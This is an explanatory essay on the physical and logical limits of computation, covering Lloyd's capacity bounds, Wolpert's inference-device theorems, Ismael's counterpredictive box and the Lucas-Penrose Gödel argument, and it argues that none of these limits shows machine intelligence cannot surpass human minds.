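# Can a system inside the universe exceed the universe's computational capacity? The limits of computation and the claim that minds cannot be surpassed

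## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

Computation is a physical process. A computer stores information in the states of its parts and processes it by changing those states, and both take space, time and energy. Physicists have calculated how much information a given amount of matter and energy can store and how many operations it can perform. These limits are enormous but finite, so every machine has a maximum. Since every machine is part of the universe, no machine can compute more than the universe can.

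The universe's total computational capacity does not determine how the systems inside it, including human brains and machines, compare with one another. A limit on that total therefore does not imply that machine intelligence cannot go beyond human minds, or at least not far beyond them, though some people draw that conclusion. Whether machines can surpass people, and by how much, depends on other evidence.

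The question comes up mostly in disputes over the "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. Anyone who doubts that this could continue for long has reason to look for a limit that would stop it. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the suggestion that self-improving AI resembles a perpetual motion machine, which thermodynamics forbids, and looks for a similar prohibition on machine intelligence. The post identifies hard limits in computability and physics, but no reason why humans would be at the ultimate one.

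### The part-whole argument

Stating the argument exactly takes two units. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two alternatives, 0 or 1. An operation, or op, is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. Both have a physical meaning. In one kind of quantum computer the spin of an atomic nucleus holds the bit, up for 0 and down for 1, and a magnetic field turns the spin over: that is one op. A system's computational capacity is the number of bits it can hold, together with the number of ops it can perform in a given time. The argument then runs:

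1. Every computer, and every brain, is a physical system inside the universe.
2. Whatever bits such a system holds, and whatever ops it performs, count towards the universe's totals.
3. Those totals are finite.
4. Therefore no system inside the universe has more computational capacity than the universe, and every such system has a finite capacity.

Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), calculated both totals and concluded that even a computer made of all the matter in the universe could not exceed them. By "universe" Lloyd means the region from which information could have reached us since the big bang. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, starts from the same premise and adds a third finite quantity, the bandwidth of the channel between an agent and its surroundings. Li argues that such an agent cannot keep a one-to-one copy of the world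 and has to work with a simplified model. The physical limits also hold for living things, and *Natural Intelligence* (2025) applies to them the same bounds that earlier work applied to computers and black holes.

AI computation is usually measured in a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.27. One FLOP takes many ops because each multiplication changes many bits in the chip. Lloyd, deliberately guessing high, allowed 100,000 ops for every tick of an ordinary computer's clock. Comparing a physical limit in ops with a machine's speed in FLOP per second therefore requires converting one unit into the other. The gaps between physical limits and machine speeds are so wide that people count them in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a million is three orders of magnitude above a thousand.

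The argument holds for computational capacity but not for every other quantity. In the LessWrong discussion *the Universe, Computability, and the Singularity*, one commenter asks whether a program written inside the universe must be less complex than the universe itself. It need not be under the standard mathematical definition, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that a short list of physical laws might generate the entire universe, while a program that prints only the Earth also needs directions for finding the Earth, which would make the part more complex than the whole. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) also raises the possibility that a computer could simulate the whole universe that contains it. Its reasoning concerns idealised computers with unlimited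 memory, which is why premise 3 is about finite totals.

The post that opened the LessWrong discussion raises a better puzzle about what a superintelligence would add, even if it had absorbed all the universe's resources, when the universe already computes its own evolution in real time and without mistakes. It would add no capacity, but it would use more of the existing capacity to work on chosen problems. Most of the operations in Lloyd's total are particles moving and interacting, and only a small fraction of the universe performs conventional digital computation. A boulder, for example, performs a vast number of operations without solving a problem for anyone. Aaronson observes in *My diavlog with Anthony Aguirre* that almost any system following rules could count as computing, so the useful question is what kind of computer it is: how many bits it has, how many operations it performs,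 and which problems it can solve in a reasonable time.

### Three claims that people run together

- (a) Nothing inside the universe exceeds the universe in computational capacity.
- (b) Nothing exceeds human minds in kind: a machine could understand nothing that people could not also understand, given enough time and help.
- (c) Nothing exceeds human minds by much in degree, that is, in speed, memory or skill.

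Claim (a) is the conclusion of the part-whole argument. Claims (b) and (c) are two versions of what this report calls the ceiling claim. A person can accept (b) without accepting (c), because a machine limited to what humans can understand might still do a century of research in an afternoon.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines superintelligence as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that one could at least imagine running. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A machine that outperforms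 every individual person could therefore still fall short of ASI.

Chalmers finds little plausibility in the view that people are already "at a limit point in intelligence space", and thinks it unlikely that human processing comes close to what physics permits. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether people might already be near-optimal at achieving their goals, and concludes that this is doubtful but cannot be ruled out. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh grants that the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than the biological limits on a brain. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but equally little reason why the limit must be far above it. Walsh was arguing against runaway growth, and he still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau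 near the human level unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. None of these judgements of plausibility rests on a measured distance between human ability and a limit.

### Computable at all, and computable in time

Claim (b) is about what a mind or machine could work out in principle, and part of that idea has an exact definition. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now known as the Turing machine. Its head moves along an endless tape of squares, reading one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and when it stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* defines a problem as computable if a computing device can solve it in principle. Some problems are not computable. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it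 will eventually stop or run for ever.

Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other by reading a description of it from its tape. A machine that can do this is called a universal computer, and an ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. Universal computers differ in speed and storage, but with enough time and memory they can all solve the same problems.

A computable problem may still take too much time or memory to solve in practice. Complexity theory studies how these requirements grow with the size of the problem, and board games show why this matters. In tic-tac-toe, an attentive adult can learn a strategy that no player can improve on, so claim (c) is true of that game. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which a player could in principle find by following every line to the end of the game and choosing the best, but that search is far too long to carry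 out. *Can Intelligence Explode?* suggests that the universe probably doesn't contain enough matter to build a perfect Go player. Perfect play therefore sets a limit on skill at chess, but that limit is well above the best human players, and machines surpassed those players decades ago.

Whether a function is computable matters less for real machines, because they are finite. Ord (2026) notes in passing in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if inputs have a maximum length, a large enough table of answers covers any function of them. Someone would still have to work out the answers to put in the table. Actual computers and brains are limited mostly by time, memory and energy.

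### Capacity is not ability

Capacity is measured in bits and ops. Ability is which problems a system solves with them, and how well and how reliably it solves them. Ability depends on both capacity and the algorithm, the set of instructions that the hardware follows. AI researchers often combine hardware and algorithms in a single figure, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Halving the work a task needs therefore raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of machines.

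Even effective compute does not increase ability at a fixed rate. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more cleverly. Walsh borrows the writer Vernor Vinge's image of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. The image works against the idea that speed alone is intelligence, but it applies less well to machine learning. The faster dog has the same brain, whereas developers use extra computing power to train larger networks, which produces a different program. Walsh himself credits much of the progress in speech recognition and computer vision to bigger networks and more data.

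A system can run short of other things before it runs short of computation. Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make a system better than people at everything, because current training methods work best where a clear automatic check can grade the answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that computation alone is unlikely to give a machine near-omniscient power, because in real-world domains extra reasoning brings diminishing returns and useful data takes physical effort to collect. That may well be right, but a machine could fall far short of near-omniscience and still be far ahead of people. Some tasks also have a limit beyond which more intelligence doesn't help. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, which is already solved, so a more intelligent system could not improve on the solution.

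A maximum number of operations limits skill only indirectly. A small system with good algorithms can outperform a large one with bad algorithms, and neither has to be near the physical maximum.

### Limits that even a superintelligence would face

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list the limits it would face.

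| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing carries information faster than light. Erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost (the Landauer limit). Computation has a maximum speed (Bremermann's limit), and a region of given size and energy holds only so many bits (the Bekenstein bound). |
| Real time | Where no simulation is precise enough, an experiment runs at the pace of the weather, organism or economy under study. |
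| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter. Building the others takes time and resources. |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement limit both prediction and control. |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need more time or memory than any practical machine has, though often only in the worst case. |
| Logic | The halting problem has no general solution, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent and workable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. |

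Every limit in the table also applies to people. Genewein and colleagues add that the list is little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

Progress could also stop well below these limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may waste much of the computing power it runs on, training data may lack what certain skills require, and the AI that starts a process of self-improvement may have flaws that stall the process early. A defender of claim (c) has to show that one of these ceilings, or another like them, lies just above the human level.

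The evidence is of very different kinds. Proofs in logic concern any device that tries to predict the world it is part of. According to Scientific American, one such proof, by David Wolpert, makes almost no assumptions about physics and may cover human reasoners too. Derivations from quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, especially Lloyd's, give maximum capacities, and laboratory measurements show how far real chips and brains are from the energy limits. Complexity theory bears on how much extra capacity would help. Only direct tests compare AI systems and people on the same scale, and they cover existing systems on chosen tasks. Estimates of the remaining room for growth combine several of these sources with extrapolation, so they are the least certain, though they come closest to addressing claim (c).

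## Logical proofs about a device inside the world it computes

The part-whole argument relies on physics for its finite totals. Other limits on a device inside the universe hold without any physics, because the device is part of what it describes or predicts.

### Counting states

In a toy universe of only eight bits, three bits form a device and the other five are its surroundings. The universe has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, and an exact description of it must be different for each one. The device has only 2³ = 8 states. If its bits read 101, the five bits outside can still be in any of 32 arrangements, so 101 cannot be an exact description of any one state of the universe. The same is true of the other seven readings. In general, each reading of an n-bit device in an N-bit universe is compatible with 2^(N−n) states of the universe, and that number is one only if the device is the whole universe.

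This proof assumes that all 256 states can occur. The laws of the toy universe could instead make its bits repeat in threes, so that the fourth bit always equals the first, the fifth equals the second, and so on. Only eight states would then be possible, one for each reading of the device, and a reading of 101 would stand for 10110110. Such a universe is compressible, meaning that a short description and a rule for expanding it give the whole state. Someone would still have to supply the rule, and a device that stored it as well would need more bits. If a weaker regularity allowed 64 states, each reading would leave eight of them possible on average.

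The real universe has many regularities, but its detailed state may still not compress enough to fit inside one of its parts. For most purposes this hardly matters, because a summary is enough. Even in the toy universe without any regularities, three bits can record how many of the five outside bits are 1, since there are only six possible answers.

### A machine that does the opposite

Predicting one fact does not require a copy of the world, so counting alone does not limit prediction very much. In 1814 the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object at one moment, and could calculate the entire future and past from them. This intellect, now called Laplace's demon, faces problems if it is part of the universe and has to announce its predictions.

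Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, and flashes the other one. Now wire it to a predictor:

1. The predictor must output "red" or "green" before the box flashes.
2. The wire carries that output to the box.
3. If the output is "red", the box flashes green and the prediction is wrong.
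4. If the output is "green", the box flashes red and the prediction is wrong.
5. There is no other output, so the predictor gets this question wrong, however much it knows and however fast it runs.

This is a diagonal argument. The name comes from a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor, who took a list of infinite sequences of digits and built a new sequence that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal. The new sequence therefore cannot be anywhere on the list. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same method.

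Josef Rukavicka published a very short version in which a person takes the place of the box. In the version quoted in *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a blog post on theoretical computer science, the person asks the device whether they will watch TV or listen to the radio this evening, then does whichever one it did not predict. The post raises two doubts, that Rukavicka seems to assume free will, which is part of what is in dispute, and that he assumes the prediction arrives in time.

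A reader's comment under the post resolves the first doubt by pointing out that a machine needs no free will to say "no" whenever it hears "yes", and vice versa. Timing is a more serious problem, because the box cannot make a forecast of tomorrow wrong if the forecast takes two days to compute, though such a forecast is useless. The post also discusses a predictor whose running time grows very slowly with the distance into the future but starts from an enormous constant. It would finish before the events it predicts only if they were extremely far off, so Rukavicka's argument about this evening would not apply to it.

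The same reader points out that the argument rules out only a predictor that announces its forecasts publicly, on demand, and is never wrong. A predictor that keeps its forecast to itself can be right about the box. If somebody else feeds the box the word "red", anyone who knows how the box works can predict that it will flash green.

### Why determinism survives

In a deterministic universe, the laws and the state of everything at one time fix the state at every later time. The box could exist in such a universe, since a program that outputs 0 when it receives 1, and 1 when it receives 0, is deterministic. A predictor that knew the laws and the past should then be able to calculate which light will flash, but the box's wiring guarantees that it fails.

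Ismael resolves the conflict by noting that, under determinism, the future follows from the *total* state of the universe, which no part of the universe can obtain. Under Newton's laws, any collection of past events, however large, is compatible with the existence of a further body whose pull would change what happens next. The collection therefore fixes the future only together with the fact that nothing else exists, and a system inside the universe could never establish that, however much data it gathered.

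Under relativity, a predictor can have information only about events whose light has had time to reach it. An event one minute from now can depend on things whose light will arrive during that minute, so the predictor cannot have seen them yet.

This is enough to defend determinism, but it doesn't fully explain why the predictor fails. The predictor would still fail on a laboratory bench shielded from nearly every outside influence for a minute. Ismael's other point explains why the problem remains even there, since the prediction is itself one of the causes of the flash. The predictor therefore needs its own output before it can calculate the flash, and whichever output it gives makes the opposite one correct. More data or computing power doesn't help as long as the box receives the prediction.

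Such interference is negligible when forecasting tides but large where people react to forecasts, as in Ismael's examples of elections and the stock market. It can also help make a prediction correct. A device asked "What answer are you about to display?" will be right whatever it displays. Ismael thinks human decisions are similar, in that a person who decides to go for a walk makes a prediction that helps make itself true.

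### Wolpert's inference devices

The box is a particular gadget, and one might hope to avoid trouble by keeping predictors away from it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that every device has something it cannot get right, whether or not anyone builds such a box. The proof needs a definition of what it is for a device to find something out, and the definition has four ingredients:

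- **U** is the set of all histories that the universe could have under its laws, each one complete from beginning to end.
- **X**, the setup function, gives the way the device is configured in each history, including the question it is to answer.
- **Y**, the conclusion function, gives the device's answer in each history, yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.
- **Γ** (gamma) is the fact in question, such as the weather in Paris at noon tomorrow. It must have at least two possible values.

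A device *infers* Γ if, for every value Γ could take, there is a setup that guarantees the device will correctly answer, yes or no, whether Γ has that value. If the weather could be rain, snow or dry, the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it rain?", another for snow and another for dry. The answer must be correct in every history where the device has that setup, so a lucky guess does not count.

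The definition does not involve time, so it covers forecasts, observations and memories. It also does not restrict what the device is made of. In Wolpert's opening example, the device is a measuring instrument together with the scientist who reads it, and the conclusion Y is a state of the scientist's brain.

The main theorem is that for any device there is a yes-or-no fact that it cannot infer. One such fact is whether the device's own answer is no. If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. The device is therefore wrong about this fact in every history, however it is set up.

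Wolpert restates this as a question about the physical future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at eleven o'clock. Each state of the universe at eleven in which the display reads yes leads, under the laws of physics, to a state at noon. The computer is asked whether the universe at noon will be in a state outside this set of noon states. No program can guarantee a correct answer, even one that contains the correct answer from the start. The result does not depend on chaos, quantum randomness or the speed of light, and it would hold for a device more powerful than any Turing machine.

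A companion result to the theorem shows that for any fact Γ, some device infers it. "Device" here means only a pair of functions, and it may be impossible to build. The theorem therefore shows that each device has some fact it cannot infer, which another device may be able to infer, rather than identifying facts that no device can infer.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if they are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If two such devices, A and B, did infer each other, A would have a setup for the question "Does B answer yes?" under which its answer always equals B's. B would have a setup for the question "Does A answer no?" under which its answer is always the opposite of A's. Because the devices are independent, some history would contain both setups, and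 in that history the two answers would be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

An example adapted from Wolpert's paper shows what remains possible. The universe is one of four cells in a grid. Each cell holds one purple and one yellow particle, each pointing up or down.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

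The purple device's setup is the row, and its answer is the purple particle, where up means yes and down means no. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its answer is the yellow particle. In row 1 the particles always agree, so the purple device set to row 1 correctly answers "Is yellow up?" In row 2 they always disagree, so the purple device set to row 2 correctly answers "Is yellow down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow one.

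To do the same for the purple device, the yellow device would need one column in which the particles always agree and another in which they always disagree. Neither exists, because every column crosses both rows and so contains one cell where the particles agree and one where they disagree. Adding more rows and columns does not help, because any column would still cross the two rows that the purple device uses.

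The theorem rules out only mutual certainty. For uncertain devices, Wolpert defines an accuracy that is 1 for a device that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If each device has two setups, and the setups are equally likely and statistically independent, the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. For instance, both devices can reach 1/2 if each answers one of its two questions perfectly and guesses at the other. In the grid, with all four cells equally likely, purple has an accuracy of 1 and yellow has an accuracy of 0.

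A stricter relation, *strong* inference, is closer to one computer emulating another. The first device must be able to force the second into any setup and correctly answer questions about the second's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are independent. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, a result Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

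Universal computers can still imitate each other, because each only has to run a copy of the other's program. Strong inference, by contrast, concerns the answer the other device actually gives in the same history while the first device is giving its own.

### Is the definition too weak?

This definition counts some odd things as inference. For example, a device infers the weather if it is asked "Will it rain?" only in dry histories and "Will it be dry?" only in wet ones, and always answers no. Its answers are always right, though nobody would say it knows anything about the weather. Wolpert accepts that a device can qualify without ever correctly answering yes, and without any record of which question it is answering. Inference can even succeed because a scientist's misreading cancels out a fault in the instrument.

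The freedom to choose X and Y causes another problem. Suppose a recorder stores the sound of a conversation, and let Y be the verdict that a perfect lie detector would give on the recording. The recorder then formally infers whether the speaker is lying, even though all the intelligence is in the function that the analyst wrote down.

These objections show that the definition can't serve as a test for knowledge, but they weaken the impossibility theorems much less. Knowledge would presumably have to meet Wolpert's weak condition and others besides. If no device can meet the weak condition for every fact, no device can meet a stricter one. Wolpert makes this argument himself, and it seems right.

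The theorems' importance is open to doubt. They show that a device must fail on a fact built from its own answer, and Wolpert acknowledges that people usually care about particular facts that may not be affected. Another reader of *Laplace's Demon* remarks that few people would complain about a demon that predicted the stock market perfectly and failed only on paradoxical questions. The stock market is a poor example because a published forecast moves prices, but the remark is fair for eclipses or protein folding.

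### A universe that contains its own simulation

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that under certain assumptions a computer can, in a precise sense, calculate the complete state of the universe that contains it.

The obvious objection is an infinite regress. A computer that simulates the universe must simulate itself simulating the universe, and so on without end. The reply relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, the second recursion theorem, by which a program can work with its own complete text without having to contain an endless series of copies. An English sentence can do something similar:

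> Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces the whole sentence, although the sentence contains only one quoted copy of its first half.

Wolpert divides the universe into a computer and its surroundings. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the universe after t steps if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. If a computer can calculate g, Kleene's theorem guarantees that for any t there is a program n\* that, when run on w, outputs g(t, w, n\*), the state at time t of a universe in which the computer started with n\* itself. The same n\* works for every w, and there is a procedure for constructing it. The simulated computer also runs n\*, so it may begin a simulation of its own, but it carries out only finitely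 many steps by time t and can therefore begin only finitely many nested simulations.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The universe runs in discrete steps under deterministic laws, and a Turing machine can calculate what those laws produce. This is Wolpert's version of the physical Church-Turing thesis.
- The universe can run any program that a Turing machine can run. The computer starts with the program and reads its data from the surroundings.
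- The surroundings have a finite number of states.
- The computer can extend its memory by any finite amount, as many times as it needs to.

The result is consistent with the counting proof because the computer can grow without limit. The finished output describes both the surroundings and the computer's entire memory at time t, so it is longer than that memory was, and the computer must have grown since then. The three-bit device in the toy universe can't grow, so it can't simulate its universe without some helpful regularity.

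The same reasoning shows that a computer simulating itself and its surroundings must always produce its output after the moment the output describes. If it had finished computing the state at time t by time t, its memory at that time would contain a description of the surroundings plus a description of that same memory, and so would be longer than itself. Wolpert proves that there is a delay but leaves open how long it has to be.

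One of Wolpert's examples shows how modest such a simulation can be. A program stores the initial state of its surroundings and only counts until time t. It then calculates the state the surroundings had reached by time t and adds a record of its own state at that time, which is easy because it was only counting. Wolpert allows that one might call this a mild form of cheating. He also describes a program that runs continuously and outputs successive states of the universe, each after it has occurred.

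Self-simulation therefore reconstructs the past. It cannot help predict the behavior of Ismael's box, which has already flashed when the output arrives. It also does not conflict with the theorem on inference devices, even though that theorem covers memories as well as forecasts. The theorem rules out a device correctly answering a question about the answer it is giving, whereas the self-simulating computer describes an earlier state of its own memory. Under the earlier paper's definitions, a computer at two different times counts as two devices.

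Wolpert does not claim that the real universe meets the assumptions, and notes that cosmology might prevent it. If the universe's totals are finite, as in the part-whole argument, no computer inside it can keep adding memory forever. Approximate versions of the result might still hold for a limited region over a limited time.

### From the universe's limit to a human limit

The step from these results to the ceiling claim can now be written out:

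1. No machine has more computational capacity than the universe.
2. No human being has more computational capacity than the universe.
3. Therefore no machine has more computational capacity than a human being.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. If a person in the toy universe consists of two bits and a machine consists of the other three, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The premises remain true if the person and the machine are swapped, so they do not show which has more capacity. The same form of argument would prove that no human being has more capacity than a mouse.

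The argument would hold with the added premise that human beings already have as much capacity as any part of the universe can have. Counting does not support that premise, because a part of the toy universe can have up to seven bits and the person has only two.

The other theorems don't single out machines either. A person who has to tell the box which light it will flash fails just as a computer does. Wolpert's definition covers the scientist's brain, so every human reasoner who fits it has a blind spot too. People and machines can share these limits and still differ in what they can understand. Neither a child nor a professor of logic can solve the halting problem in general, but they differ a good deal in what else they can solve.

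The theorem about two devices comes closest to comparing a person with a machine. If their setups are independent, they cannot both infer each other's answers with certainty. One might still infer the other's, as purple does yellow's, but the proof does not establish which. A machine could in principle predict a person who could not predict it, as long as it kept the forecast from anyone inclined to defy it. A logical proof of human advantage would have to show that human minds escape a limit that applies to machines. Some philosophers have tried to show this using Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

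## Arguments from computability that human minds cannot be surpassed

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of proof so exact that a machine can apply them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, a statement about whole numbers that in effect means "F does not prove this statement". This statement is called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F does not prove G(F), so G(F) is true. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including false statements such as 0 = 1.

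The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates people from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in several books. It runs:

1. Suppose a computer program reproduces all of a mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic. The statements it can prove are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because no competent mathematician accepts 0 = 1.
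3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician therefore knows something that F does not prove, so the program does not reproduce the mathematician's reasoning after all.

Since F could be any system, no program could be a complete copy of the mathematician's mind. The argument is consistent with a machine having any amount of skill short of proving its own Gödel sentence, so a computer that proves impressive new theorems does not refute it.

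Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas restated the argument as two examinations. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine offers a model of the mind, and Lucas asks whether the model is consistent. If its maker cannot vouch for its consistency, the model fails the first examination. If its maker can, Lucas knows that the model's Gödel sentence is true, but the model cannot prove that sentence and so fails the second.

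The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's proof establishes only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F, which here is all of the mathematician's own reasoning, is consistent. Nobody knows that about their own reasoning, so people would fail Lucas's first examination too. The great logicians Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine each proposed a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

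A mathematician can reasonably claim to know that a simpler system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent and that its Gödel sentence is true. But a computer can prove the same sentence if it starts from those axioms and the further axiom that they are consistent. The computer will then have its own Gödel sentence, and people seem to be in a similar position. For example, Lucas cannot consistently accept the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently accept this sentence", but everyone else can. As with Wolpert's inference devices, a reasoner has a blind spot that others need not share.

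*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes that Turing answered the argument from Gödel's theorem by dropping the requirement of consistency. The theorem does not apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes and later corrects them, as mathematicians also do.

### Penrose's repairs

Another reply to Lucas is that a mathematician might be running a program without knowing which one, and so could never write down its Gödel sentence. Penrose answers that the procedures mathematicians use "ought all to be knowable", since mathematicians believe they understand what they are doing. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) presents this answer with sympathy, but the answer makes a strong assumption about self-knowledge. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that linguists still struggle to write down, and mathematical insight could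 easily be similar.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a subtler version, part of which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The mathematician supposes "I am F". Because they trust their own reasoning, they can then trust F, and also F′, which is F plus everything that follows from the supposition. They conclude that G(F′) is true. Since this conclusion follows from the supposition, F′ should contain it, but by Gödel's theorem F′ does not. Penrose infers that the supposition is false. The mathematician has to trust their own reasoning in general, but doesn't have to check F for errors.

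That trust leads to a contradiction even without any mention of a machine. Suppose Anna is certain that everything she accepts is true, and considers the sentence "Anna never accepts this sentence". If she accepted it, it would be true, so she would not accept it. She concludes that she never accepts it, but this conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has now accepted it. Because the contradiction arises without the supposition "I am F", it cannot be evidence against that supposition. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, the logician Peter Koellner argues that Penrose's reasoning probably has logical problems beyond repair, even if the mathematician makes no mistakes. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey of this literature, traces all these arguments to misreadings of Gödel.

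Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the argument in another way, by disputing the common view that a system cannot prove its own consistency. The formula that Gödel showed to be unprovable means "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Formal arithmetic cannot restrict "number" to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the formula is false in some exotic structures, where infinitely large "numbers" encode proofs that nobody could write down. Artemov replaces the formula with an endless series of statements: 0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove every statement in the series, and also prove that a computable procedure finds a proof of each.

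Artemov counts this as a proof of consistency inside the system, and writes that it dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. The second claim seems too strong, because Artemov agrees that Gödel's original formula remains unprovable. A machine limited to those axioms therefore still cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and Lucas's step 3 still holds. The result mainly weakens the looser claim that no machine could check its own consistency in any sense. The usual reply, that people do not know their own consistency either, is a stronger objection to Lucas.

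Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that if human mathematical reasoning is consistent, then either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof will ever settle. Only the first option supports the claim that minds cannot be surpassed, but even then people would have one ability that computers lack, and computers could still be better at everything else. The brain is also a physical object, so if it does something no computer can do, engineers could in principle build an artificial device that uses the same physics.

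### What physics would have to allow

The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute everything that any physical process can compute. It is a claim about nature that a discovery could refute. If it is true, some program could in principle reproduce everything a mathematician's brain does. This contradicts Penrose's position, so he rejects the thesis. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum states inside microtubules, tiny tubes in the brain's cells, collapse according to a law that no computer could reproduce. They also propose that human understanding depends on these collapses.

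A process that computes something no Turing machine can compute would be hypercomputation. One much-studied proposal relies on general relativity and on a kind of universe called a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. It would solve the halting problem in four steps:

1. An engineer starts a computer on some program and sets it to send a signal if the program ever stops.
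2. The computer follows a path through spacetime on which its own clock runs for ever.
3. The engineer follows a different path. After a finite time on their own watch, they reach a point where the computer's entire infinite history lies in their past.
4. If a signal has reached them by then, the program stops. If none has, it never will.

Einstein's equations allow such a spacetime, for example inside an idealised rotating black hole, with the computer outside and the engineer falling in. This is unlikely to work in a real black hole, because light from the computer's endless future would reach the engineer compressed into a moment, at energies that would probably destroy both the engineer and the region they were trying to reach. The computer would also need an endless supply of power, spare parts and memory, which is impossible if the universe has only finite amounts of them. Even if black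 holes do allow such computation, nothing like it happens in a human brain.

Nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer could be built. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, gives the Church-Turing thesis as the reason, but a working hypercomputer would refute the physical version of the thesis, so the thesis can't be used to rule one out. The better reason is that computers have so far been able to calculate the predictions of well-tested physical theories as accurately as anyone has needed. An ordinary computer can also work out anything a quantum computer can, though it may take impractically long. The thesis is therefore well supported but unproven, and anyone who thinks the brain violates it needs evidence from physics or neuroscience, which Gödel's theorem does not provide.

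### Truths that no algorithm reaches

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply Gödel's theorem to the universe. They assume that a complete theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, and so would leave some truths unproved. They say these truths include physical facts, such as the detailed internal state of a black hole. To account for these facts, they add to the theory a set of truths that no algorithm could list, and they call what lies beyond algorithms "non-algorithmic understanding". They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because every simulation runs an algorithm. They cite Lucas and Penrose as having shown that such understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof.

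A forerunner of the paper, *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), claimed that people grasp such truths non-algorithmically. But in *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) write that their argument concerns nature, not human minds, and that they take no side on how the brain grasps Gödel's truths. They add that the usual objection to Lucas, that human reasoning may be inconsistent, does not affect their argument because nature cannot be inconsistent.

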